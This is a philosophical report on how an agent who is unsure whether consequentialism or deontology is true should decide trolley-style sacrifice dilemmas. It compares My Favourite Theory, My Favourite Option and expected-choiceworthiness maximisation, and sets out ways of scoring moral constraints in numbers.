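# Sacrificing one to save many when unsure which moral theory is true

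## The decision to be made and the case used throughout

A sacrifice dilemma, or one-versus-many case, is a choice in which harming one or a few people would save a larger number. Moral theories disagree about such choices, most sharply between consequentialism and deontology. Consequentialism judges an act by the state of affairs it brings about, so if five deaths are worse than one, the agent ought to prevent the five. Deontology judges an act by whether it conforms to moral norms, such as duties and rights, and in its familiar versions some acts are wrong however good their results.

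This report is about an agent who must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save many, and who can't simply follow one moral theory because she is unsure which is true. She thinks consequentialism may be true, but so may a deontological theory that forbids the sacrifice, and she has to act before the question is settled. Catholic theologians argued over similar problems from the sixteenth century onwards, but the modern literature is recent. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) counted only one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the topic at length.

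### Switch, footbridge and transplant

The standard examples come from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who did it, but could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one person's death would save five. Yet we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and most of us find the judge's option appalling.

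Foot's explanation relies on a distinction between negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, and positive duties, which are duties to aid them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would have to injure someone to aid others, and the duty to aid is generally weaker than the duty not to injure. Foot preferred this account to an older Catholic principle, the doctrine of double effect, under which it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but does not aim at as an end or a means.

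In the switch case from Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985), the driver has fainted, and a passer-by standing next to a switch can turn the trolley away from five workmen and onto one. If she does nothing, she lets five people die but kills nobody. A rule that killing one is worse than letting five die would therefore forbid her to turn the trolley, but Thomson thought it plain that she may. In the transplant case, five patients will die today without new organs. Their surgeon could save them by killing a healthy young man with the right blood type, who has come in for a check-up and refuses to give up his life for them. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man off a bridge into its path. Everyone Thomson asked about the transplant and footbridge cases said that the killing would be wrong.

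Thomson's own solution had two parts. First, the bystander takes something that already threatens five people and makes it threaten one instead, whereas the surgeon does not redirect the patients' organ failure onto the young man. Second, the bystander uses means that do not in themselves infringe anyone's rights. Turning a trolley wrongs no one if the trolley misses, but shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. Graham (2017), in *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, reports that Thomson later came to think she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution, and adds that no solution is uncontroversial.

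Consequentialists don't face this puzzle. If nothing else important follows from the act, acting in any of the three cases results in one death instead of five, so the agent ought to turn the trolley, push the man and operate. Deontologists need a reason to treat the cases differently, and they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes some theories based on what the agent intends, others based on whether she causes a death or merely allows or redirects it, and others based on the victim's right not to be used without consent. On the rights-based theories, the cases differ because the surgeon needs the young man's body to save the five, whereas the bystander would save her five just as well if the side track were empty.

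These accounts can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the body of the one man stops the trolley from reaching them. Thomson thought the bystander may still turn the trolley, but a strict ban on using people implies that she may not. So when an agent gives some credence to "deontology", it matters which version she has in mind.

### Constraints, absolute and otherwise

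The deontological theories in these disputes share a constraint, which is a moral rule against a type of act that holds even when breaking it would bring about a better outcome. For example, a constraint against killing forbids a person to kill one innocent person even when that is the only way to stop two other murders. Someone who thought murder very bad but accepted no constraint against it would commit one murder to prevent two.

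The opposing theory is aggregative. It adds up harms and benefits across people, so saving enough lives outweighs the loss of any one life. Utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that sums everyone's welfare, is the clearest example. Adding in this way is more controversial than it looks. The philosopher John Taurek argued in the 1970s that the numbers should not count when one must choose whom to save, and Thomson suspected that Taurek would toss a coin at the switch.

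Deontologists also disagree about whether saving enough lives can justify breaking a constraint. An absolutist theory has constraints that no number of lives can outweigh. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, give the example of Roman Catholic moral theology, which has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. In threshold deontology, a constraint holds only until the number of lives at stake passes some level (Rawling, *Deontology*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a rule against killing unless the killing would save 1,000 or more people. Under that rule, the surgeon may not operate to save five patients, or even 999. The absolutist and the threshold deontologist give the same verdict when five lives are at stake, so a person's reaction to the ordinary footbridge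 case does not show which of them she agrees with.

### Unsure of the facts, unsure of the theory

An agent at the switch may be unsure what to do for two different reasons. The first is that she may not know the facts. Foot noted that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold in the tunnel wall and survive. Thomson imagined that the five "workmen" might be mafiosi who had tied the sixth man to the rails, hoping someone would turn the trolley. More information would remove this kind of doubt.

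Moral uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains when someone has all the relevant information. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do, but not whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. Someone facing a sacrifice dilemma is in the same position if she knows who will die under each option but cannot tell whether a moral constraint forbids the killing.

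Her credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1. Throughout this report, p is her credence in consequentialism. When deontology is the only rival she takes seriously, her credence in it is 1 − p. Nobody supposes that real people have such exact credences. MacAskill and colleagues use them for convenience and think all their arguments would still hold with vaguer ones.

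Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option. Some theories may only rank the options. Others also support claims about how much better one option is than another, for instance that A is slightly better than B and much better than C. Numerical scores can represent these theories, but if one set of scores fits a theory, so does any set obtained by multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each. So only the relative sizes of the gaps between a theory's scores are meaningful, and nothing so far establishes that a gap of 1 on one theory is as large as a gap of 1 on another.

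The third term, "appropriate", describes what the agent ought to choose given her uncertainty between theories, rather than what the true theory requires of her. MacAskill and colleagues call one option more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the agent's options and beliefs would prefer it.

A medical example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the difference between the two standards. A doctor can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. She ought to prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. Her doubt is about facts, and philosophers disagree about whether moral doubt works the same way. If it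 does, the appropriate option for someone unsure which moral theory is true may be one she is sure the true theory would not rank first.

### How philosophers divide

The opinions of professional philosophers suggest that an agent should be slow to resolve her uncertainty by settling on one moral theory. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed. On the switch case, with five people ahead and one on the side track, 63.4% accepted or leaned towards switching and 13.3% towards not switching. On the footbridge case, with the same five lives at stake, 22.0% favoured pushing and 56.0% favoured not pushing.

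The rest, more than a fifth each time, gave some other answer. In PhilPapers' detailed results for the switch question, 7.7% were undecided and 6.2% thought there was no fact of the matter. For the footbridge, the figures were 8.6% and 4.9%. The cross-tabulation of the two questions covers 1,401 respondents. Close to half of them, 690, endorsed switching without endorsing pushing, and another 370 endorsed both. Only seven would push but not switch.

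Philosophers also disagree about the theories behind these verdicts. Of the respondents, 30.6% endorsed consequentialism, 32.1% deontology and 37.0% virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person. Some endorsed more than one. Among the philosophers who answered both this survey and its 2009 predecessor, most views changed very little, but the largest change was a 5.9-point shift towards leaving the switch alone.

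These figures don't establish what p should be. Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, and Bourget and Chalmers decline to treat philosophers' views as a guide to the truth, since it is unclear whether philosophy converges on it. An agent who set p at 0.22 because 22% would push would also be confusing support for pushing with support for consequentialism, which is higher. But the figures do show that people who have spent years with the arguments still disagree, so an agent who sets p at exactly 0 or 1 owes some explanation of what she has seen that they have missed.

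### The three-option case

Comparing ways of handling this uncertainty requires a case with numbers. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) introduces the one used here, the double trolley problem, as a test for software agents. A trolley is heading for X people. The agent can push a large man into its path, which stops the trolley but kills him, divert it onto a second track, where it will kill two people, or do nothing. Every outcome is certain, and X is 5 unless stated otherwise.

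| | Push one man | Divert onto two people | Do nothing, and X people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | −1 | −2 | −X (here −5) |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

In the consequentialist row, each option's value is minus the number of deaths, regardless of who causes them or how. Ecoffet and Lehman label this row utilitarianism. Pushing ranks first whenever X is more than 1, and diverting ranks above doing nothing whenever X is more than 2.

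The scores in the deontological row reflect only harm that the agent causes. Doing nothing scores 0 because she causes none. Diverting scores −1, and pushing scores −4 because many deontologists regard it as a much graver wrong. Ecoffet and Lehman cite the doctrine of double effect, since the large man's body is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas the deaths on the second track are a foreseen by-product. Diverting also scores −1 in another of their cases, where a single person stands on the side track, so the number is better read as a grade for a type of act than as a count of victims. The doctrine gives a reason for ranking pushing below diverting, but the figure of −4 is stipulated, and −40 would fit the doctrine equally well.

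This deontology is stricter than Thomson's. On the usual convention, an option is permissible only if the theory ranks no alternative above it. Here diverting ranks below doing nothing, so the theory forbids turning the trolley at all, a position few respondents in the survey held. The theory is also absolutist, since doing nothing scores 0 however large X becomes, and no number of lives saved can raise pushing or diverting above that. Its constraints nevertheless have finite scores, and much of what follows depends on whether such scores represent them fairly.

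When X is 5, the rows are mirror images. Each theory scores diverting 1 point below its highest-ranked option and 3 points above its lowest-ranked one. Diverting is therefore neither best nor worst under either theory, much like Jackson's drug A. This symmetry holds only when X is 5. With 100 people on the main track, consequentialism scores diverting 98 points above doing nothing, while the deontological scores stay the same.

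Some questions are clearer without a middle course. The two-option case drops the diversion and leaves, in effect, Thomson's footbridge.

| | Push one man | Do nothing, and X people die |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | −1 | −X (here −5) |
| Deontology | −4 | 0 |

At X = 5, pushing scores 4 points higher than doing nothing under consequentialism and 4 points lower under deontology. Unless the agent tosses a coin, they must follow one theory completely and the other not at all.

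She must first decide whether to weigh the theories against each other or simply follow the one she finds most likely. If she weighs them, she must assign a number to the constraint, then find a common scale for the two theories, and then choose a policy for when one theory outweighs the other despite her low credence in it. If adding up the values looks hopeless, she can use a voting or bargaining procedure between the theories instead. She must also decide whether she is choosing for this trolley case alone or for every case like it.

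## Following the likeliest theory or weighing them all

Some philosophers hold that when an agent is unsure whether consequentialism or deontology is true, her doubt usually makes no difference to what she ought to do. In their view, what she ought to do depends on her beliefs about the facts and on whichever moral theory is true. If consequentialism is true, she ought to push the man off the footbridge even if she is nearly sure that pushing him is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view externalism and names Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden among its defenders.

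### Whether moral doubt should count at all

Externalists agree that doubt about the facts matters. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) describes a police officer who has promised to practise her shooting. She is 90% sure that the range is empty, but she should not shoot because a cleaner may be behind the targets. Harman compares her with Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive. He is 90% sure that he has a duty to teach her, but some conservative speeches have left him 10% sure that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If moral doubt worked like factual doubt, he would have to break his promise if the possible wrong were grave enough. Harman thinks he should teach her anyway. If he refused, his daughter could reasonably resent it, even if she knew that he only wanted to avoid a moral risk.

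Harman's main argument is about blame. She holds that people are blameworthy for an act only if they "subjectively" should not have done it, meaning that it was the wrong thing to do given their own state of mind. If moral credences help determine what someone subjectively should do, then a person who does something terrible because he is certain of a false moral view has acted as he subjectively should and escapes blame. Harman denies that a false moral view excuses anyone, so she concludes that moral credences don't help determine what someone subjectively should do. She admits that her claim about excuses is controversial, and she tries to make it plausible rather than prove it. In one of her examples, someone unsure between utilitarianism and Kantianism could push one person in front of a train to save five. Others have puzzled over how to compare the stakes under the two theories, but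 Harman thinks that nothing of moral importance depends on the answer.

In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) objects to the motive behind hedging against moral error. He imagines Carla, who is baking a cake for a fundraiser. She is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains syrup, but she remembers keeping arsenic in a similar one. Martha is nearly sure, and correctly so, that eating steak is permissible. Carla would do something seriously wrong by using the bottle, but Weatherson thinks Martha may eat the steak, though he grants that this view is not intuitive. He argues that if Martha ordered tofu purely as a hedge, she would be acting out of concern for doing what is right, whatever that turned out to be, rather than for the things that matter morally. He calls this motive "moral fetishism", a term he borrows from the philosopher Michael Smith.

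He also argues that the simplest rule for playing safe undermines itself. Under this rule, it is always wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. Someone who accepts the rule and knows she is unsure whether eating steak is wrong can deduce that it is wrong for her, so she can't coherently remain unsure. The rule doesn't apply to someone on the footbridge, because neither of her options is certainly permissible. Pushing is wrong if deontology is true, and standing by is wrong if consequentialism is true. Only the complaint about motive applies to her.

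MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person can care both about doing right and about what makes acts right, such as keeping promises or sparing people pain. Someone who cared only about rightness would lack something, but so would someone who learned that an act was wrong and felt no pull to change course. They also point out that Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might violate the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle. This is a large concession, since an agent who hesitates to push because she may be using the man as a mere means, and hesitates to stand by because five people will die, has concerns of this sort. Sepielli's *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation* (2016) also answers Weatherson and notes that Hedden had endorsed the fetishism argument.

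MacAskill and colleagues agree with Harman that being certain an act is right doesn't by itself excuse it. Hitler would be to blame for the Holocaust even if he had been certain that it was right. They defend people who have looked hard at the facts and the moral arguments and still can't tell what is right. Harman would answer that anyone who believes a wrong act is required cares too little about whatever makes it wrong. They reply that we can't expect more of someone than that she do her best to find out what is right.

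Sepielli (2017) revises the view differently in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*. He replaces the agent's actual confidence in each theory with the theory's probability given her evidence, and he distinguishes several "orders" of subjective rightness. A slaveholder's confidence in slavery would then not excuse him if he had good evidence against it. Harman had argued that such revisions leave the view uninteresting. Sepielli disagrees, because the revised view still specifies what would count as the agent's best attempt to do what she has objective reason to do. If he is right, p should be the credence that her evidence supports, which may differ from her actual credence.

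The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Weatherson considers another objection fatal. If the agent needs a rule for acting under moral doubt, she may doubt that rule too, and then need a rule for that doubt, without end. MacAskill and colleagues answer that being able to doubt any given rule does not mean being able to doubt every rule at once, since people can keep track of only a few levels. They sketch a procedure in which the agent goes up the levels until she reaches a rule she does not doubt, then follows it. The encyclopedia also cites Philip Trammell's 2021 result that, under moderately strong assumptions, the rival rules come to agree on how to rank the options as the levels go up. The agent may therefore become sure which option is best without ever settling which rule is right. The regress also arises outside ethics, since anyone who believes in rational choice can doubt what makes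 a choice rational.

According to the encyclopedia, Hedden's main argument is that a rule that takes moral beliefs into account would have to compare how much is at stake under different theories, which nobody can do. This is a serious problem for some of the methods below, but it can't show that moral beliefs are irrelevant, because at least one method uses them without comparing stakes.

None of this refutes externalism, and its defenders can accept that there is sometimes moral advice nobody is in a position to follow. But an agent who turns to Harman's view learns only that she ought to push if consequentialism is true and ought not to if deontology is, which she already knew. Something also seems wrong with ignoring moral doubt when one would lose nothing by respecting it. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal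 welfare probably has no moral value but finds the opposite view plausible too. It would be odd of her to order the foie gras, even if it turned out to be permissible.

### My Favourite Theory

The simplest way to take moral doubt into account is to follow the theory one thinks most likely. Edward Gracely proposed this in 1996, and it is now known, slightly mockingly, as My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, observes that many people already live this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to do what their theory requires. The method needs no common scale, since only one theory's verdict counts. On the footbridge, the agent pushes if p is above 0.5 and stands by if it is below.

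Following the likeliest theory causes some trouble when two theories are tied. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who divides his credence evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life one. If he may follow either, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, added a clause that stops an agent from switching to whichever of the tied theories she has violated most recently. They added another that lets an agent use a less likely theory to choose when her favourite theory is indifferent, as in Jane's case.

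The more serious fault appears in a sacrifice dilemma from MacAskill and colleagues. Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in a form of utilitarianism and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory that forbids the killing. She then realises that her form of utilitarianism is really two subtly different theories, which she finds equally likely.

| How Sophie divides up the theories | Her credences | Her favourite theory | Verdict |
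|---|---|---|---|
| One form of utilitarianism | Utilitarianism 60%, non-consequentialism 40% | Utilitarianism | Kill one to save ten |
| Two forms of utilitarianism | Utilitarianism 30% and 30%, non-consequentialism 40% | Non-consequentialism | Do not kill |

Both forms of utilitarianism permit the killing, so Sophie is as confident as before that it is permissible. She has only changed how she counts theories, but the verdict reverses. To apply the method, she needs to know whether two moral views are versions of one theory or separate theories.

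Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two views are versions of the same theory only if the agent is certain that she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. On this test, Sophie should let the ten die unless she can be sure that her two forms of utilitarianism will never conflict. But the test divides theories so finely that an agent may have very little credence in her favourite. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who must choose between a larger total benefit, distributed unequally, and a slightly smaller one, distributed equally. She is 98% sure of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, but she is unsure how much extra. Her credence is therefore split among 98 versions, at 1% each, all of which favour the equal distribution. The remaining 2% is in utilitarianism, which makes it her favourite theory, so the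 method requires her to choose the unequal distribution, which she is 98% sure is wrong.

Deontology is easily split in this way. The test treats absolutism and threshold deontology as rival theories unless the agent is certain that she will never have to choose between killing one person and letting thousands die. Suppose that p is 0.4, all of it in a single version of consequentialism, and that she divides the other 0.6 equally between three deontological theories, all of which forbid pushing one man to save five. My Favourite Theory then requires her to push the man, although she is 60% sure that she must not.

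Gustafsson still thinks he can meet this objection. The critic may be relying on the idea that one should do what is most likely to be right, which has problems of its own. Or the critic may feel that the 98 prioritarian theories belong together. In that case there must be some non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. This reply is fair but incomplete, because an agent can't use the grouping until someone says what it is.

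He has nevertheless given up My Favourite Theory for a different reason, which concerns choices made over time. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, though she doesn't know which. Afterwards she will choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other. Under My Favourite Theory, she should take the risky option whichever theory the paper supports.

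Suppose the first theory is true. Given her credences, the paper then has a 0.6 chance of supporting it, so by that theory's values her plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average. The safe option would have been worth 4. The same calculation applies if the second theory is true. So she can work out before reading the paper that her plan is worse than the safe option, whichever theory is true. Gustafsson's proof covers any shift in credence smaller than 0.25, and he also gives a more complicated version in which the stakes do not depend on what she learns. He never compares values across theories, so a defender of My Favourite Theory can't dismiss the argument by calling such comparisons meaningless.

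### My Favourite Option

Sophie's difficulty disappears if she follows My Favourite Option, which is to choose the act most likely to be permissible across all her theories. Killing one to save ten is 60% likely to be permissible however she divides utilitarianism into different versions, so she kills the one. Under the same rule, Tracy chooses the equal distribution, as she surely should.

But under My Favourite Option, it makes no difference how wrong an act would be. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with another sacrifice dilemma, in which an agent can seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to another group. She gives 51% credence to the view that harming people is morally no different from failing to prevent harm, and 49% to the view that the difference is important. Holding back would be a small mistake if the first view is true, because the two harms are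 nearly equal, but going ahead would be a grave wrong if the second is true. Under both My Favourite Option and My Favourite Theory, she should go ahead, because she finds the first view more likely. MacAskill and colleagues call this morally reckless, and think it is worth accepting a slightly higher chance of doing wrong to avoid the risk of a grave wrong.

A sceptic can ask how anyone knows that a "grave" wrong on one theory is worse than a "slight" wrong on another. Gustafsson takes the worry seriously, since moral theories don't usually specify how their values compare with those of other theories. But he doesn't think it is a good defence of My Favourite Option. The agent who reads the paper takes the risky option under this method too, so she ends up with the same inferior plan. He also argues that any method that doesn't compare theories will either share this fault or make her choice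 depend on options no longer available to her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia notes further defects in My Favourite Option. Its verdicts can depend on how finely the agent divides up her options, much as those of My Favourite Theory depend on how she divides up theories. It can also have her prefer a first option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

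The alternative is to let both the likelihood of a theory and the size of what it puts at stake affect the decision. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, does this with a weighted average. The agent takes the score that each theory gives an option, multiplies it by her credence in the theory, and adds up the results:

Expected choiceworthiness of A = c₁ × CW₁(A) + c₂ × CW₂(A) + …

Here c₁ is her credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is that theory's score for option A. An option is appropriate if no other has a higher total. When consequentialism and deontology are the only theories she takes seriously, the formula becomes:

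Expected choiceworthiness of A = p × (consequentialist score of A) + (1 − p) × (deontological score of A)

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the appeal of averaging with a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would save either Anne, with a welfare of 50, or Charlotte, with a welfare of 100. Splitting it would save both, each with a welfare of 49. Susan is sure that she should maximise total welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it counts for nothing. Treating only Anne has an expected choiceworthiness of 50, as does treating only Charlotte. Splitting the drug scores 49 if Charlotte's welfare doesn't count and 98 if it does, for an average of 73.5.

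Splitting the drug is clearly the sensible choice, but neither My Favourite Theory nor My Favourite Option can recommend it, because each of Susan's theories ranks some other option slightly higher. Both theories imply that splitting is wrong, yet Susan can conclude that she ought to split the drug without losing any confidence in either, so her conclusion must use a different sense of "ought" from theirs.

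The direct argument for MEC is an analogy with factual uncertainty. The standard advice to someone unsure of the facts, whether about biology, the weather or anything else, is to choose the option with the highest expected value. It would be arbitrary to make an exception for moral propositions alone. Even if moral truths hold necessarily, that doesn't justify an exception, because mathematical truths are necessary too and we can still be uncertain about them. Someone who hasn't worked out the 1,000th decimal digit of π should be willing to pay about 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is 7.

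People may not know whether they are unsure about the facts or about morality. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman who is certain that she must not eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience, which is a question of fact, or about what it takes to be a person in the moral sense. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different decisions, she might have reason to spend a lot of money finding out which kind she had before ordering dinner, which seems absurd.

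Weatherson draws a different analogy, with uncertainty about what is good for oneself. Bob knows that the paintings in a gallery are beautiful and that they will leave him cold. He thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that seeing beautiful things would make his life go better anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he skips the gallery and walks home. MacAskill and colleagues suspect that this seems right only because Bob could spend the time on something he enjoys. If he had two equally long and easy routes home, and one passed some beautiful buildings, they think he should take that one. This second version removes a real distraction from the first, but the two sides have little left to appeal to except their reactions to cases.

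Even if the analogy succeeds, it shows only that moral and factual doubt call for the same decision rule, not which rule that is. If the right response to factual risk is to give extra weight to bad outcomes, as the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory permits, then the agent should respond to moral risk in the same way. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, and use the plain average as a default. They also restrict MEC to cases in which the agent has definite credences, each theory specifies how much better one option is than another, and the theories' scores are comparable. Susan's theories meet these conditions easily because they assign the same value to Anne's welfare and differ only over Charlotte's, but consequentialism and deontology have much less in common.

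### The three-option case with five lives at stake

Suppose for now that the scores in the three-option case do share a scale, and that X is 5. The expected choiceworthiness of each option is then:

- Push one man: −1 × p − 4 × (1 − p) = 3p − 4
- Divert onto two people: −2 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = −1 − p
- Do nothing: −5 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = −5p

Diverting beats doing nothing when −1 − p is greater than −5p, which happens when p is above 0.25. Pushing beats diverting when 3p − 4 is greater than −1 − p, which happens when p is above 0.75. So the agent should do nothing if p is below 0.25, divert the trolley if p is between 0.25 and 0.75, and push the man if p is above 0.75. At exactly 0.25 or 0.75, two options tie.

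| p | Push | Divert | Do nothing | MEC | My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.7 | −1.1 | −0.5 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 0.4 | −2.8 | −1.4 | −2.0 | Divert | Do nothing |
| 0.6 | −2.2 | −1.6 | −3.0 | Divert | Push |
| 0.9 | −1.3 | −1.9 | −4.5 | Push | Push |

The methods give different advice unless the agent is fairly sure of one theory. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option switch from doing nothing to pushing as p passes 0.5, and never recommend diverting, because neither theory ranks it first. For the same reason, externalists would never tell her to divert if one of these two theories is true. If diverting is not an option, MEC also recommends pushing when p is above 0.5 and doing nothing when it is below, because the gap between the two options is 4 points on each theory. MEC differs from the simpler methods here only because diverting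 is a compromise that is nearly as good, on each theory, as that theory's top option.

Diverting the trolley is a hedge that gives up 1 point for certain to avoid the risk of losing 4. But it is an uncomfortable choice, because the agent kills two people knowing that this is wrong whichever theory is true. If consequentialism is true, she should have stopped the trolley by killing only one person, and if deontology is true, she should have killed nobody.

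Some philosophers hold that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, which would rule out diverting. MacAskill and colleagues think this principle is too strong, since it would also forbid Susan to split the drug. They prefer a weaker one, that she never does what she believes to be wrong *instead of something she believes to be right*. At p = 0.5 the agent can satisfy this, because she has no belief about which option is right. At p = 0.7 she thinks that pushing is probably right, but diverting still scores higher under MEC, at −1.7 against −1.9. If a credence of 0.7 is enough for belief, diverting breaks even the weaker principle, and a defender of MEC has to allow exceptions to it.

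One could also object to MEC from the other side by arguing that no acceptable method would ever tell someone to push a man to his death. MacAskill and colleagues answer a similar complaint, that MEC demands too much of people, by saying that the complaint counts one consideration twice. The same reply works here. The horror of pushing is a reason to doubt consequentialism, so it should already have lowered p. Someone whose p is still above 0.75 has taken that horror into account and still finds consequentialism much more likely.

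## Expressing a constraint in numbers

In the three-option case, the agent should push the man only if p is above 0.75, but that threshold depends on the score of −4 that Ecoffet and Lehman gave to pushing. A score of −40 would raise it to 0.975, and −400 to 0.9975. The agent therefore has to decide what kind of numbers, if any, suit the deontological theory she has in mind before she can average scores across theories.

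### A finite weight on killing

The simplest method puts an extra weight, K, on killing. Killing someone scores −K, and each death the agent allows scores −1. In the two-option case, pushing scores −K and doing nothing scores −X, so pushing ranks higher only when X is greater than K. Consequentialism is the special case in which K is 1.

This suits threshold deontology. If a rule against killing gives way only when 1,000 lives are at stake, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as natural to treat killing as 1,000 times worse than letting someone die. The agent can find K by asking how many lives would make the killing right, without needing a feel for units of wrongness. She can use different weights for different acts. If redirecting a threat has a weight of 3 and pushing someone has a weight of 1,000, a bystander may turn the trolley from five people onto one but not onto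 two, and she may not push anyone to save five.

A finite weight also gives sensible answers about risk. If an act will certainly save five people but has some chance of killing a bystander, a deontologist who sets K at 1,000 may accept a chance of up to 0.5%, since 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. Deontologists need to allow some risk of killing, because driving a friend to the airport is plainly permissible even though it might kill a pedestrian.

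Some prefer to limit risk directly, so that an act is permissible if its chance of breaking the constraint is below, say, 10%. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed that such a limit can permit two acts separately but forbid doing both at once. In their example, two skiers are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the agent can save each group only by shooting the skier. She may shoot a deliberate killer but not someone unaware of the danger, and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being unaware. She may therefore shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is unaware is 15.4%, so she may not kill both with a single bullet, although she apparently may with two.

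Finite weights avoid this. If K is 100, shooting one skier has an expected disvalue of 8 and saves ten people, while shooting both has an expected disvalue of 16 and saves twenty. She gets the same verdict whether she considers the shots together or separately.

### Constraints that never give way

However large K is, some number of lives exceeds it, so this method misrepresents an absolutist. *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (Colyvan, Cox and Steele, 2010) examines how far standard decision theory can accommodate such theories. It models absolutism by giving absolutely prohibited acts a value of minus infinity, absolutely obligatory acts a value of plus infinity, and all other acts finite values. No number of lives can then justify pushing the man.

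Scoring every prohibited act at minus infinity makes them all equally bad. Foot's tram driver must kill either five men or one. If every killing scores minus infinity, his options tie, and the theory gives him no reason to steer towards the one. An infinite score also outweighs any finite score in an average, so if someone unsure of the theory averages its scores with those of other theories, it can override them even if they think it is very unlikely to be true.

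Two-part scores work better for the driver's case. The first number is −1 if the act violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and the second records the lives lost as a negative number. The agent compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break a tie. Pushing the man scores (−1, −1) and doing nothing scores (0, −X), so doing nothing ranks higher whatever X is. The driver's options score (−1, −1) and (−1, −5), so the driver steers towards the one.

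Under risk, however, two-part scores are as rigid as infinite ones. The agent averages each part separately, so a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone slightly lowers the first number, and no rescue can make up for that. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) argues that theories giving some reasons infinitely more weight than others risk becoming irrelevant to real decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. According to the encyclopedia, Chad Lee-Stronach proposed a repair that combines two-part scores with a rule for neglecting very small probabilities.

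Absolutists can also use ordinary finite scores. In *Axiological absolutism and risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend absolutism with orthodox expected utility theory. They let each extra life saved add less than the one before, so that the total can never pass some limit. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 points and killing an innocent person scores −1,000, no rescue can justify definitely killing someone, but a large enough rescue can justify an almost 10% risk of doing so.

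Under one formula with the right shape, n lives are worth 100n/(n + 10) points. Five lives are then worth about 33 points and 990 lives are worth 99. The drawback is that an agent using the formula would rather save 990 people for certain than take a 98% chance of saving a million, because a million lives are worth slightly less than 100 points and 98% of that is less than 99. Someone who thinks every life matters equally will find this hard to accept.

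The table shows the result of applying each method to the two-option case. Its last column gives the largest chance of killing a bystander that the agent may take to save five people for certain.

| Scoring method | Push one man | Do nothing, and X people die | When pushing ranks higher | Largest risk for five lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite weight, K = 1,000 | −1,000 | −X | X above 1,000 | 0.5% |
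| Infinite disvalue | −∞ | −X | Never | None |
| Two-part score | (−1, −1) | (0, −X) | Never | None |
| Limited value of lives | −1,000 | −100X/(X + 10) | Never | About 3.3% |

The deontological row of the three-option case resembles the last of these with the limit set at zero, so the deaths of the X people have no weight. That is harsher than most absolutists would want, since they usually recognise some duty to save lives.

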